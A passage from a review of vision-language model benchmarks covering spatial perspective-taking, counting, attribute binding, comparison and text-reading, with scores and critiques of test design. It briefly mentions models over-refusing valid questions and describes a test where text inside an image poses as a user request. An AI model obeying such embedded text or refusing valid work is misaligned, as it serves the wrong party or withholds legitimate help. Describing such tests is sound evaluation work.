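| MME-CC, spatial part | Street views and a map, or several views of a home | Locations, compass directions, counts | At most 2.4% on the map task | 96% | 31% (GPT-5) |

#### ViewSpatial-Bench

ViewSpatial-Bench has about 5,700 multiple-choice questions across five tasks. One of its templates is "If you stand at object 1 facing object 2, where is object 3?" A program computes the answer from the objects' positions. In one example, Li and colleagues place a bookshelf at (1.2, 0.5), a window at (1.2, 3.5) and a sofa at (3.2, 1.5) on a floor plan, and ask where the sofa is for someone standing at the bookshelf and facing the window.

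1. Subtract the bookshelf's position from the window's to get the direction the person faces: (0, 3).
2. Subtract the bookshelf's position from the sofa's to get the direction of the sofa: (2, 1).
3. Find the angle between the two directions: about 63 degrees clockwise.
4. Convert the angle into words. Anything from 22.5 to 67.5 degrees is "front-right".

The sofa is only about four degrees from counting as "right", and a careful person might well describe it that way. To avoid this ambiguity, the benchmark leaves "front" and "right" out of the wrong options whenever the correct answer is "front-right".

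In 2025, GPT-4o scored 35%, not far above chance. *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 57.9% for Qwen3.8-Flash, 57.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 56.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. *S-Agent* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.4's score from 45.6% to 60.0% by giving it a memory of the scene and tools that locate objects and estimate depth. These are large improvements on GPT-4o's score, but the best system still gets 40% of the questions wrong.

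On average, the models in the 2025 tests did slightly better from a person's viewpoint (35.7%) than from the camera's (33.2%). GPT-6 Astra shows the same pattern, with scores of 60.6% and 53.2%. Li and colleagues suggested that training images might favour third-person viewpoints. The mix of tasks is a simpler explanation. The camera group includes questions about which way a person is facing, and models do so badly on these that the group's average makes the camera's viewpoint look harder than it is. Dai and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.6% on such questions and GPT-5.4 without tools scored 27.9%, where chance is about 26%. The same models scored 61.9% and 60.2% when asked for the direction of one object from another as the camera sees them.

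Scores in the person group vary just as much. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% when asked where things were from the viewpoint of someone in the photograph, but 38.9% when it had to imagine standing at a given place in a room. The photographs and the room scans come from different collections, so differences between the images may account for some of the gap.

Li and colleagues trained a small model on about 43,000 examples from the pipeline that produced ViewSpatial-Bench, and its score on the benchmark rose from 36% to 82%. The same training added less than one point on VSI-Bench's questions about relative direction, which are similar but use video, and almost ten points on route planning. Some of what the model learned carried over to other tasks, but much less than its gain on ViewSpatial-Bench would suggest.

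#### VSI-Bench and its corrected version

VSI-Bench has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of homes, offices and factories. Four of its eight tasks concern the arrangement of a space: counting objects, finding the nearest one, giving a direction and completing a route. Three require measurements, and one requires putting objects in the order they appeared.

Yang and colleagues give partial credit for counts and measurements because requiring an exact match would be too strict. They compare the relative error with ten limits, from 50% down to 5% in steps of five percentage points, and the score is the share of limits that the error falls below. If a stool is 50 cm high and a model estimates 56 cm, the error is 12%, which is below eight of the ten limits, so the answer scores 0.8.

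People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, about 33 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in 2024. They scored between 94% and 100% on arrangement and order, but were much closer to the model on measurements, since someone watching a video of a room can only guess its floor area. Yang and colleagues examined 163 of the model's wrong answers and attributed about 71% to spatial reasoning, which includes distance, direction and changes of viewpoint, and the rest to perception or language.

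Since then, *SpatialSpeak* (2026) has reached 73.0% with a model of only four billion parameters. *ReVSI* gives good reasons to doubt that this score is as close to human performance as it looks. VSI-Bench takes its answers from three-dimensional scans, which sometimes miss objects plainly visible in the video or get their sizes wrong. Many models also receive only 16 to 64 frames of the video, which may not show the object in the question.

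Some questions are also too easy to guess. A model that always answers "two" scores 62% on the counting task. Two is correct in 53% of cases, and partial credit adds the other 9 points. For example, if there are three chairs, "two" is off by a third but still scores 0.4.

*ReVSI* relabelled 381 scenes by hand, wrote new questions, and made separate versions for different numbers of frames. It also excluded large objects as places to stand, because "stand at the bed" leaves a lot of room for different answers. Commercial models such as Gemini did about as well on *ReVSI* as on VSI-Bench, or better, while open models lost up to 40%. VSI-Bench had evidently underrated some models and overrated others.

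Scores fall especially far for models trained for this kind of test. *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026) describes a model that led on VSI-Bench but lost 14.9 points on ReVSI, while its base model lost 6.3. One change in ReVSI helps explain the larger drop. VSI-Bench always has the person face the second object, whereas ReVSI sometimes has them face away from it. In the bookshelf example, turning around would move the sofa from front-right to back-left. The training data had only the facing version, and the trained model's results on the two versions moved in opposite directions. A model that had learned to change its viewpoint should do well on both versions.

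#### MME-CC and the problem of old scores

In MME-CC's map task, the model gets two street-level photographs and a satellite map with seven marked places, and has to say where each photograph was taken. It must get both right, so a blind guess succeeds at most 2.4% of the time. In the second task, the model gets the compass direction of one indoor view and has to work out the direction of another. This is one of the few tests with an absolute frame of reference. In the third, the model counts the different pieces of furniture across several views of a home, so it has to recognise a sofa it has already counted.

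People scored 96% on a sample of the spatial questions, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 31%. The selection of questions widened this gap. Zhang and colleagues used leading models to filter out very easy or uninformative questions, along with near-duplicates, and removed about half of the original pool.

The scores also date from 2025, and models have since become much better at combining views. Fu and colleagues tested current models on MindCube-Tiny, which requires a model to build up a scene from a few views. GPT-6 Astra scored 84%, and the best general model, Tencent's Hy4, scored 91%. MME-CC's tasks are different and may still be hard, but its 31% score is no longer good evidence that models can't relate one view to another.

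### What another person sees

Psychologists distinguish two levels of perspective-taking. Level 1 is knowing what another person can see. In the café photograph, the boy on the step is looking across the road, so he cannot see the sign over the door behind him. Level 2 is knowing how things look from where that person is. A "6" on a table, for instance, looks like a "9" to someone on the opposite side. Level 2 usually develops later in children because it requires them to transform what they see.

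*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlipSet, a test built around this difference. Each photograph shows a card with a few characters on it and a toy monkey on the other side. The level 2 question is what the monkey sees on the card. If the card reads "81" to the camera, the options are "18" (correct), "81" (the camera's view), "78" (similar to the right answer) and "87" (unrelated).

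The 103 models averaged 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 34%. Most of the models were consistently making the same mistake, since about 76% of all answers repeated the camera's view.

Wang and colleagues gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures. The models averaged 90% on a basic visibility judgement, which is close to level 1, so they could tell that the monkey's view differed from the camera's. They averaged 26% when they only had to rotate the characters, without considering the monkey's viewpoint, and 10% on level 2. Models that were better at rotation tended to be better at level 2, but success on the visibility task made no difference to level 2 scores.

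This result is weakened by a mismatch between the answer key and the scene the paper describes. In the answer key, "d" becomes "p", as it would for someone looking at a flat card from the opposite side. But the paper describes the card as standing upright with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would then see a blank sheet or, if the card were transparent, a mirror image in which "d" becomes "b". If the card had the same text on both sides, the monkey would see "81", which the test counts as the egocentric answer. The models' preference for the camera's view is too strong to dismiss, but some of it may be a reasonable interpretation of an odd picture.

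The models tested in FlipSet were also open ones with at most 90 billion parameters, well behind the best models of 2026. Results for stronger models are mixed. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61% across a range of spatial tasks, while people scored 88%. The gap between people and the best model was widest on perspective tasks, at 51 points. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on directions from a pictured person's viewpoint in ViewSpatial-Bench, where chance is 31%. Models can now often work out what is on someone's left, but they may not be able to work out how a particular object looks to that person.

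### Viewpoint and voice in VC-IFEval

VC-IFEval's "perspective and role-play" type requires both this geometric ability and writing in a character's voice. Given a constraint such as "Describe the street as the boy on the step sees it," a response might sound exactly like a bored ten-year-old but mention that he keeps reading the OPEN TILL 6 sign, which is behind him. Another could leave out the sign and put everything visible from the step on the correct side, but fail the role-play requirement because it is a list in flat prose.

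He et al. use GPT-4o to judge whether a response satisfies each constraint, and a single verdict doesn't distinguish these two cases. GPT-4o is also a poor choice for checking the geometry, since it scored only 36% on ViewSpatial-Bench's questions from a person's viewpoint, where chance was 27%. Checking a finished description may be easier than answering such questions, but the judge could easily miss the sign and pass the response because of its voice. A high score on this type of constraint is therefore better evidence of convincing writing than of perspective-taking. Splitting the constraint in two would fix this, with one part covering what the boy can see and where it is, and the other covering how he talks.

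## What do attribute, comparison and counting constraints test?

VC-IFEval lists attribute, comparative and counting constraints as three separate types, but counting and comparison build on attribute recognition. In the café photograph, a model must judge colours correctly to count the blue chairs or say whether the woman's coat is darker than the van. In CLEVR's programs, counting and comparison questions likewise share their filtering steps with attribute questions.

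### Attribute binding

Attribute binding means matching each property to the object it belongs to. A model that registers only red, blue, a cube and a ball can't tell a picture of a red cube and a blue ball from one of a blue cube and a red ball. A picture with only one coloured object can't test attribute binding, because there is nothing to mix up. In the café photograph, a model that matches colours to the wrong objects might report a blue bicycle.

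Benchmarks often test fine distinctions like this with pairs of images that differ in only one respect. *VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,084 such pairs, with a caption for each image. The two images may differ in an object (a dog on a couch becomes a doll), an attribute, the number of objects, or their positions (a plate of cookies and a cup of coffee change places). A model gets full credit for a pair only if it picks the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption.

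| Full credit (%) | Object | Attribute | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.1 | 76.9 | 86.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 46.8 |
| Idefics2, a small open model | 67.6 | 67.0 | 47.0 | 4.8 |
| Idefics2 after training on similar pairs | 93.3 | 86.7 | 80.5 | 69.3 |
| CLIP | 78.1 | 57.8 | 18.2 | 1.5 |
| CLIP after training on similar pairs | 86.4 | 75.9 | 72.3 | 1.3 |

CLIP's scores on position are far below the 16.7% expected from chance. This can happen when a model gives the same caption the higher score for both images, because it gets no credit for those pairs. People also score well below 100%, which suggests that some pairs are unclear, so GPT-4o's lead over people on objects and attributes means little.

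The fairly good attribute scores are only weak evidence that models bind attributes to objects. If an edit turns a red cube green, only one of the two pictures contains green, so a model can match the captions without knowing which object is green. The position edits are stricter because they swap two objects, so the pictures differ only in arrangement. Some of the drop in scores from attributes to positions may therefore come from the kind of edit. A proper test of attribute binding would also use swaps, such as a red cube and a blue ball against a blue cube and a red ball.

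*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the same four kinds of change but made the task harder by requiring a model to describe the change, name the object and draw a box around the changed region in each image. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59 on objects, 46 on attributes, 42 on positions and 26 on counts. GPT-5.4 scored between 18 and 22 on all four.

GPT-5.4's low scores probably have more to do with where it drew boxes than with how it described the changes. Its descriptions were about as close to the reference descriptions as those of most other commercial models, but its boxes overlapped the correct regions much less. Box placement may also explain part of Gemini's low score on counts, because a change in number can involve several objects in one image and only one in the other.

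### Counting in four steps

Counting the blue chairs involves four steps. A model may not follow them in this order, or at all, but they are useful for sorting its errors.

| Step | In the café photograph | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the instances | Find all five chairs | The model misses a chair that is partly hidden |
| Apply the filter | Keep the three blue ones | It includes a red chair or a similar object |
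| Count each one once | Go through the blue chairs | It skips or repeats chairs that stand close together |
| Report the total | Write "three" | It writes the number it expects |

*CompareBench* (Cai, 2025) includes a counting test called TallyBench, which has 2,000 images and covers 49 categories of object. Under its instructions, partly hidden objects count if they are still recognisable, but reflections do not. Without a rule on reflections, two careful people could disagree about the number of chairs in the café photograph, because the wet road may reflect them.

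Nine commercial models scored between 55% and 96% on TallyBench, and people scored 98%. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at about 95% each. Even strong models failed on some pictures of spoons, stacked books, birds and chickens that people found easy. Cai attributes such failures to partly hidden objects, look-alikes and small repeated details. These causes roughly match the first three steps.

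Larger numbers make all of these steps harder. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) tests counting with 1 to 12 objects, and GPT-4o could hardly count beyond five. GPT-4o is also the judge in VC-IFEval, so its scoring of a constraint such as "Count the vehicles on the main street" is doubtful when there are more than a few vehicles.

A wrong total doesn't show whether the model misidentified a color or miscounted. If an image has three blue chairs and the model reports four, it may have included a red one or counted a blue one twice. A correct total can also result from two errors, as when a model misses a blue chair but includes a red one. Asking the model to mark each chair it counted would expose these errors.

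### Exact matches and average errors

Two common measures of counting performance are exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are exactly right, and mean absolute error, the average distance between the answer and the true count in either direction. The two can rank models differently, as in this invented example with five photographs.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Exact match | Mean absolute error |
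|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 40 | – | – |
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 41 | 0% | 1 |

Across five photographs, Model A makes a single error of 20, so its mean error is 4. Model B is off by one on every photograph, so its mean error is 1. Model A is clearly better for counting chairs outside a café, while Model B may be better for estimating the size of a crowd.

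In *UNICBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro got more image counts exactly right than GPT-4o (20.3% versus 16.6%), but its mean error was larger (90.0 versus 43.2).

Even two kinds of average error can rank models differently. Root-mean-square error squares each error before averaging and then takes the square root, so a few very large mistakes have more influence than they do on mean absolute error. *Count Anything at Any Granularity* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro had a lower mean absolute error than GPT-5 (5.5 against 7.8) but a higher root-mean-square error (27.1 against 15.0).

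Dividing each error by the true count, as VSI-Bench does, keeps crowded pictures from dominating the average. In the invented example, Model A's average relative error is 10% and Model B's is 26%, so Model A is ahead again. But exact match is the natural choice for a constraint that requires an exact number, because the average error can be small even when a model fails seriously, such as by counting four legs on every five-legged dog.

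### Familiar objects with unusual counts

A model may report the usual number of parts for a familiar object, whatever the picture shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by altering familiar things. The researchers added a leg to 91 kinds of animal, a stripe to the Adidas logo, and a row or column to game boards. They also changed flags and chess positions, and included optical illusions and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern.

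The five models tested answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17%, ranging from 13.9% for GPT-4.1 to 20.3% for o4-mini. About 76% of their answers were the ones that would have been correct for the unaltered pictures. On pictures of animals with an extra leg, their accuracy averaged 2%.

The overall average slightly overstates the models' ability because it includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 51% and guessing would give 50%. Their average for the other six areas is 11%. People working under time limits did far better, scoring between about 45% and 96%, though the tasks were not trivial for them.

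When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35%. The backgrounds probably cued the familiar answers, although removing them may also have made stripes and legs easier to see.

GPT-5 did no better in a later test. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that it answered 93% of counting questions correctly on ordinary images but 15% on altered ones. On the altered images, 84.5% of its answers gave the count expected in an ordinary image.

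#### CounterCount

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider range of objects and mostly small numbers, so that a wrong answer is less likely to come from difficulty with counting itself. It covers 379 subjects and 228 countable attributes, such as legs, wheels and chimneys. An image generator produced a normal picture of each subject and then an altered version, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels. People checked all 554 pairs.

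| Test | Who answered | Usual images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 16.0% |
| Vo and colleagues | o4-mini | 100% | 20.3% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1% | 19.5% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There*, counting | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| CounterCount | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| CounterCount | Qwen3.8-27B | – | 62.1% |
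| CounterCount | Gemma-4-31B | – | 64.6% |
| CounterCount | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| CounterCount | People | 98.9% | 97.5% |

The higher scores on CounterCount may partly reflect better models, but the images also differ. A giraffe with five heads is harder to overlook than a dog with one extra leg. Still, the best score on altered images is well below what the same kind of model gets on normal ones. Normal images are also a poor test, since Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on them but below average on the altered versions.

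The models chose the usual count in 77% of their errors, so most of the errors were not random miscounts. Each question had four options, and the usual count was one of the three wrong ones, so random errors would have fallen on it about a third of the time. The models did about as badly when they had to supply the number themselves, so the multiple-choice format did not cause the errors.

Models were also much worse at noticing missing parts than extra ones. They gave the usual count 64 to 67% of the time when the edit removed something, compared with 22 to 36% when it added something. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that missing parts are easier to overlook. The wording of the questions may also matter. If a photograph shows a cat with three legs, the fourth could be hidden, so a careful person might answer "four" to "How many legs does this cat have?" but "three" if asked how many legs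 are visible.

The people in the study knew to expect oddities because they had qualified by answering ten trial questions, six of which used altered images. When the models were warned that some images were altered and told to count only what they saw, their average rose by about four points to 54%. The gap is therefore real, even if the original comparison was a little unfair to the models.

Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference. The models evidently recognised the parrot in the picture and then relied on learned facts about parrots. An image-free baseline would miss part of this reliance, because "this animal" doesn't suggest a particular number without the picture.

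Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the scores may understate what the models can do. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on altered images rose by only about four points, though stronger models may benefit more.

### Where counts and positions get lost

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or may have detected it and still reported the usual number. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) looks for the point where such information is lost by examining the image encoder, the connecting layers that convert its output into a form the language model can use, and the language model's output.

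At each stage they trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's internal representations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that stage in an easily extracted form. They also trained probes on shuffled labels to check that success didn't come from the training alone.

The pictures were computer-drawn scenes with one to four objects for the counting task, and with one object above, below, left or right of another for the position task. Chance accuracy was 25% on both tasks. The table compares the probes with the models' written answers.

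| Model | Count: encoder | Count: connecting layers | Count: written answer | Position: encoder | Position: connecting layers | Position: written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP 7B | 96.6% | 95.6% | 82.0% | 50.4% | 57.0% | 26.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 50.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 93.1% | 94.0% | 73.8% | 50.5% | 49.0% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 81.2% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 37.6% |

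Probes can easily recover the number of objects from the encoder and the connecting layers, but the language model often fails to output it. Some of this gap may arise because probes are trained on examples of this exact task. Even so, the encoder evidently captures the difference between three objects and four.

Chandhok and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their conclusion that position is different and that the encoder itself fails to capture it. LLaVA-1.5 13B answered 74% of the position questions correctly, although the probe on its encoder scored only 50.5%. A language model without the image scored about 26%, so LLaVA wasn't guessing from the text. Its language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must have contained more about position than the probe detected.

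The probe's design may explain this, because it averaged over all parts of the image, which tends to blur where each object is. It is safer to conclude that position is harder to extract than number, and that some models lose more information about position after the encoder. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NEXT, for example, gave worse answers than the probes on their encoders.

These are small open models from 2023 and 2024, and the counts go no higher than four. But other studies support the result on counting. Vo and colleagues found that probes on image encoders could detect the number of legs with 95% accuracy, even though the models they tested almost never reported an extra leg.

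Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention models gave to different parts of the altered images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the parts to be counted got 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. When the researchers artificially increased that attention, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3 points across 14 open models. The gain is small, especially since they chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so lack of attention probably only partly explains the errors.

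### Comparison as a second step

A comparison requires a model to make two judgements and relate them. To say whether a coat is darker than a van, the model has to judge both shades and then decide which is darker. A mistake in either judgement can make the answer wrong, but doesn't always. If one picture has 12 dogs and another has five, a model that counts nine and five will still pick the picture with more dogs. If the pictures have six and five dogs, being off by one may be enough to get the comparison wrong.

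Cai's CompareBench has 1,200 multiple-choice questions of four kinds. Each of the 600 quantity questions shows a grid of four TallyBench pictures and asks, for example, which has the most dogs. The 200 geometry questions compare dimensions such as length, width and thickness. The 100 spatial questions ask which of several marked objects or points is nearest to the camera or highest above the ground. The 300 time questions ask which of four historical scenes, landmarks or public figures is the earliest, with people ordered by birth date.

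| Accuracy (%) | Quantity | Geometry | Spatial | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.2 | 39.5 | 34.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.8 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.2 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 | 83.7 |
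| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7 | 72.0 | 82.0 | 76.7 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97.0 | 87.5 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 91.6 |
| People | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 31.7 | 81.9 |

The quantity scores suggest that models can often compare quantities correctly even when they miscount. The two best Gemini models got about 95% of single counts right on TallyBench. If their errors were independent, they would get all four counts in a grid right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). They scored 96 to 97% on the grids, so they presumably chose the right picture in many cases where at least one count was wrong.

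On geometry, even the best model scored more than ten points below people. Some of these errors come from comparing the wrong property rather than misjudging size. Cai found that strong models confused an object's length with its height.

Comparison can also be harder than counting, particularly for weaker models. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested eight models on scientific figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 89% on counting and 90% on comparison, and GPT-5.2 scored 76% and 78%. Five of the six weaker models did worse on comparison than on counting. The largest Qwen model scored 65% on counting and 50% on comparison. Errors in reading each value may add up when models compare them, or the comparison questions may have been harder for other reasons.

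The time questions in CompareBench test knowledge of dates as well as vision. People scored 32%, where chance is 25%, because few of them know when a particular politician was born or when a landmark opened. Models did much better by recognising the person or building and recalling the date. This makes the overall scores misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 11 points higher than people overall, but when the time questions are excluded, people score 98.7% and the model scores 94.4%.

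## What do text-reading constraints test?

VC-IFEval puts transcribing, interpreting and locating text into a single constraint type. Many benchmarks use an even broader label, OCR, which originally meant only turning a picture of text into characters a computer can process. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a small OCR model, lists ten tasks as "general OCR", including translating text and classifying images.

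Most OCR tasks involve finding text, transcribing it, extracting a value, or reasoning with the result, so an OCR score means little without the name of the task.

### Four tasks on one receipt

Suppose a photograph shows this shop receipt:

```
JONES
MILK 1.20
BREAD 2.50
APPLES 1.80
DISCOUNT 0.50
TOTAL 5.00
0.50 OFF WHEN YOU SPEND 5.00 OR MORE
```

| Task | Question | Correct answer | Usual measure |
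|---|---|---|---|
| Finding text | Where is the word TOTAL? | A box around the word | Overlap with the correct box |
| Transcribing | What does the whole receipt say? | The seven lines above | Edit distance |
| Extracting a value | How much did the customer pay? | 5.00 | Match with the recorded value |
| Reasoning | How much would the customer have paid without the apples? | 3.70 | Match with the recorded answer |

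To extract a value, a model has to connect a number to its label. With a chart, it may also have to judge a bar's height against an axis, and a transcription of the chart's text would not include that height.

In the reasoning question, the bill without the apples is 3.70, which is too low for the discount. A model that subtracts 1.80 from the total will wrongly answer 3.20, even if it has read every character correctly.

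The overlap measure for finding text divides the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes by the total area they cover. A small error in position lowers the score more when the text is small. If the correct box is 50 pixels wide and 10 high, a box of the same size placed one pixel too far right and one pixel too low scores only 79%.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's text into the correct text. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives the normalised edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. Many benchmarks subtract it from 1 and report the result as a percentage similarity.

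Suppose a model reads "APPLES 1.80" as "APPLE 1.60".

1. Insert the missing S.
2. Replace the 6 with an 8. The texts now match, so the edit distance is 2.
3. Divide by 11, the length of the longer text including the space. The normalised distance is 0.18, and the similarity is 82%.

The missing S and the wrong price count equally, although only the wrong price is harmful. A long document can have a high similarity score even if it contains a few serious errors.

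### From TextVQA to OCRBench v2

Visually impaired people who ask questions about photographs often need a model to read something. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextVQA to meet this need, with 45,336 questions on 28,408 images. *DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) did the same for documents, with 50,000 questions on more than 12,000 pages. People answered 94% of the DocVQA questions correctly, well ahead of the models of the time, which struggled most with questions that depended on a document's structure. Both benchmarks mark only the final answer, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model misread a word or that it looked in the wrong place.

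By 2025, DocVQA scores were close to the maximum. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) cites 96.4% for Qwen2.5-VL and 98.1% for people. The human figure is higher than the original one, probably because of a more lenient scoring rule. But the high scores depended on upright pages. When Fu and colleagues rotated the DocVQA images, another model, InternVL3-14B, fell from 90.9% to 35.2%.

OCRBench v2 has 10,000 questions and groups its 23 tasks into eight abilities. Two of these involve finding text. Referring requires only the location, while spotting requires the location and the words. Recognition means transcribing text, extraction means collecting values, and parsing means rebuilding a table, chart or page in a structured format. The other three abilities are understanding, calculation and knowledge reasoning.

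This division exposes failures that a single score would hide. On questions that ask for both an answer and its position, InternVL3-14B gave the right answer 78.3% of the time, but its bounding boxes overlapped the correct ones by an average of only 12.9%. Some groups still mix different skills. The calculation group includes maths problems converted into images, so a low score there may have little to do with reading.

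### Current scores by task

Models now score close to the maximum on transcribing clean text and answering questions about a single page. They are much less reliable at finding text, rebuilding complicated pages and reading photographed documents. *CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on five tasks. The table gives scores for five of the models, including the best on each task.

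| Score (%) | Finding | Transcribing | Parsing | Extracting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 94.0 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69.6 | 92.9 | 64.3 | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.6 | 87.3 | 67.9 | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.6 | 82.9 | 65.4 | 67.1 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2 | 74.3 | 63.7 | 63.5 | 78.6 |

The columns use different measures, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide to difficulty. The transcription measure also ignores the order of the text, so a model that swapped the prices of the milk and the bread would still get full marks.

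Claude Opus 4.8's score for finding text is so low that the format of its answers may be part of the cause. Peng and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, but models learn different ways of writing coordinates. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 1.2% on spotting in Fu and colleagues' tests, but 51.6% on the benchmark's official leaderboard, *ocrbench v2*, when the prompt used the model's own format.

GPT-4o, the judge in VC-IFEval, scored 0% on spotting and 27% on referring in Fu and colleagues' tests. Format may also explain some of this, but the scores give little reason to trust GPT-4o to judge whether a response has linked words to the right place.

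Extraction scores depend heavily on the documents. On the March 2026 leaderboard for OCRBench v2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 scored between 90% and 94% on English extraction. In CC-OCR v2, no model reached 70%. For that benchmark, Peng and colleagues removed items that even small models could solve and added failures from systems in real use, so its scores probably understate how well models do on ordinary paperwork.

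Whole-page parsing shows an even larger contrast between benchmarks. OmniDocBench has 1,651 pages and averages scores for text, formulas and tables. The model in the *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* scored 96.7% on it, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, another small specialist model, scored 96.3%. On PureDocBench, which *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced, the same two models scored 82.3% and 65.4%. PureDocBench's pages were generated from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. The pages may also be harder.

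PureDocBench has three versions of each page: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and one that has gone through a real camera, photocopier or messaging app. Across 58 models, the average score was 3.3 points lower on the second version than on the clean one, and 11.6 points lower on the third. A model's score on clean scans is therefore a poor guide to how well it will read a photographed receipt.

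Length matters as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.4% on DocVQA's single pages but 72.5% on the long documents in *SynthDocBench* (2026).

### Reasoning with the text

*OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) has 1,500 questions about receipts, forms, charts, notices and posters. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 89.3%. On a sample of 300 questions, it scored 90.5% and people scored 96.0%.

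The questions require three kinds of reasoning. In the first, a model applies a printed rule to a case, as in the apple question. In the second, it infers an unstated rule from several examples. In the third, it works backwards to a missing fact, such as a hidden discount that explains the final total. The 18 models averaged 74% on applying rules, 83% on inferring them and 80% on working backwards. Li and colleagues conclude that models are better at spotting patterns or finding plausible causes than at checking a case against a printed rule.

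To separate reading from reasoning, they changed what five of the models received for the 300 sampled questions.

| What the model received with the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| The image | 80.7% |
| The image and a transcript from a separate OCR system | 81.3% |
| A transcript that preserved some of the layout | 74.4% |
| A plain transcript | 71.5% |
| Nothing else | 16.5% |

Adding a transcript to the image raised scores by less than one point, so misread characters probably caused few of the errors. Replacing the image with a plain transcript lowered scores by nine points, because a page's layout carries information that the words alone do not. All 18 models also did worst on posters, web pages and other items where layout matters most.

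A careful reader also has to notice when a question has no answer. For example, nobody can tell from the Jones receipt how much change the customer got, because it doesn't show how much money they handed over. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests this with 1,600 questions that rely on blurred, missing or contradictory information. GPT-5 detected the problem in 15% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 15 models, in 50%.

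When the prompt included an instruction to check first, GPT-5's rate rose to 84%. That shows it could detect most of the problems but did not usually look for them. The instruction also made some models refuse more of the valid questions. Newer models may do better without a reminder, but a benchmark with only answerable questions can't measure this.

### When the text in the image is a request

In one category of MM-IFEval-Pro, the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, the user asks only for a transcription of an image that contains a written request for a different task. The correct response copies out the request. A model fails if it carries out the request instead.

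A model that follows a request written in an image has usually read the text correctly but mistaken it for an instruction from the user. The distinction matters whenever someone gives a model a letter, web page or receipt that another person wrote. Text-reading constraints therefore test whose instructions a model follows as well as whether it can read.

A program passes a response if its normalised edit distance from the text in the image is below 0.1. The Jones receipt shows how much error this allows. Its TOTAL line has ten characters, and the whole receipt has exactly 100, counting spaces and line breaks. The table applies if the program divides the edit distance by the length of the longer text, as in the earlier example.

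| Correct text | Response | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
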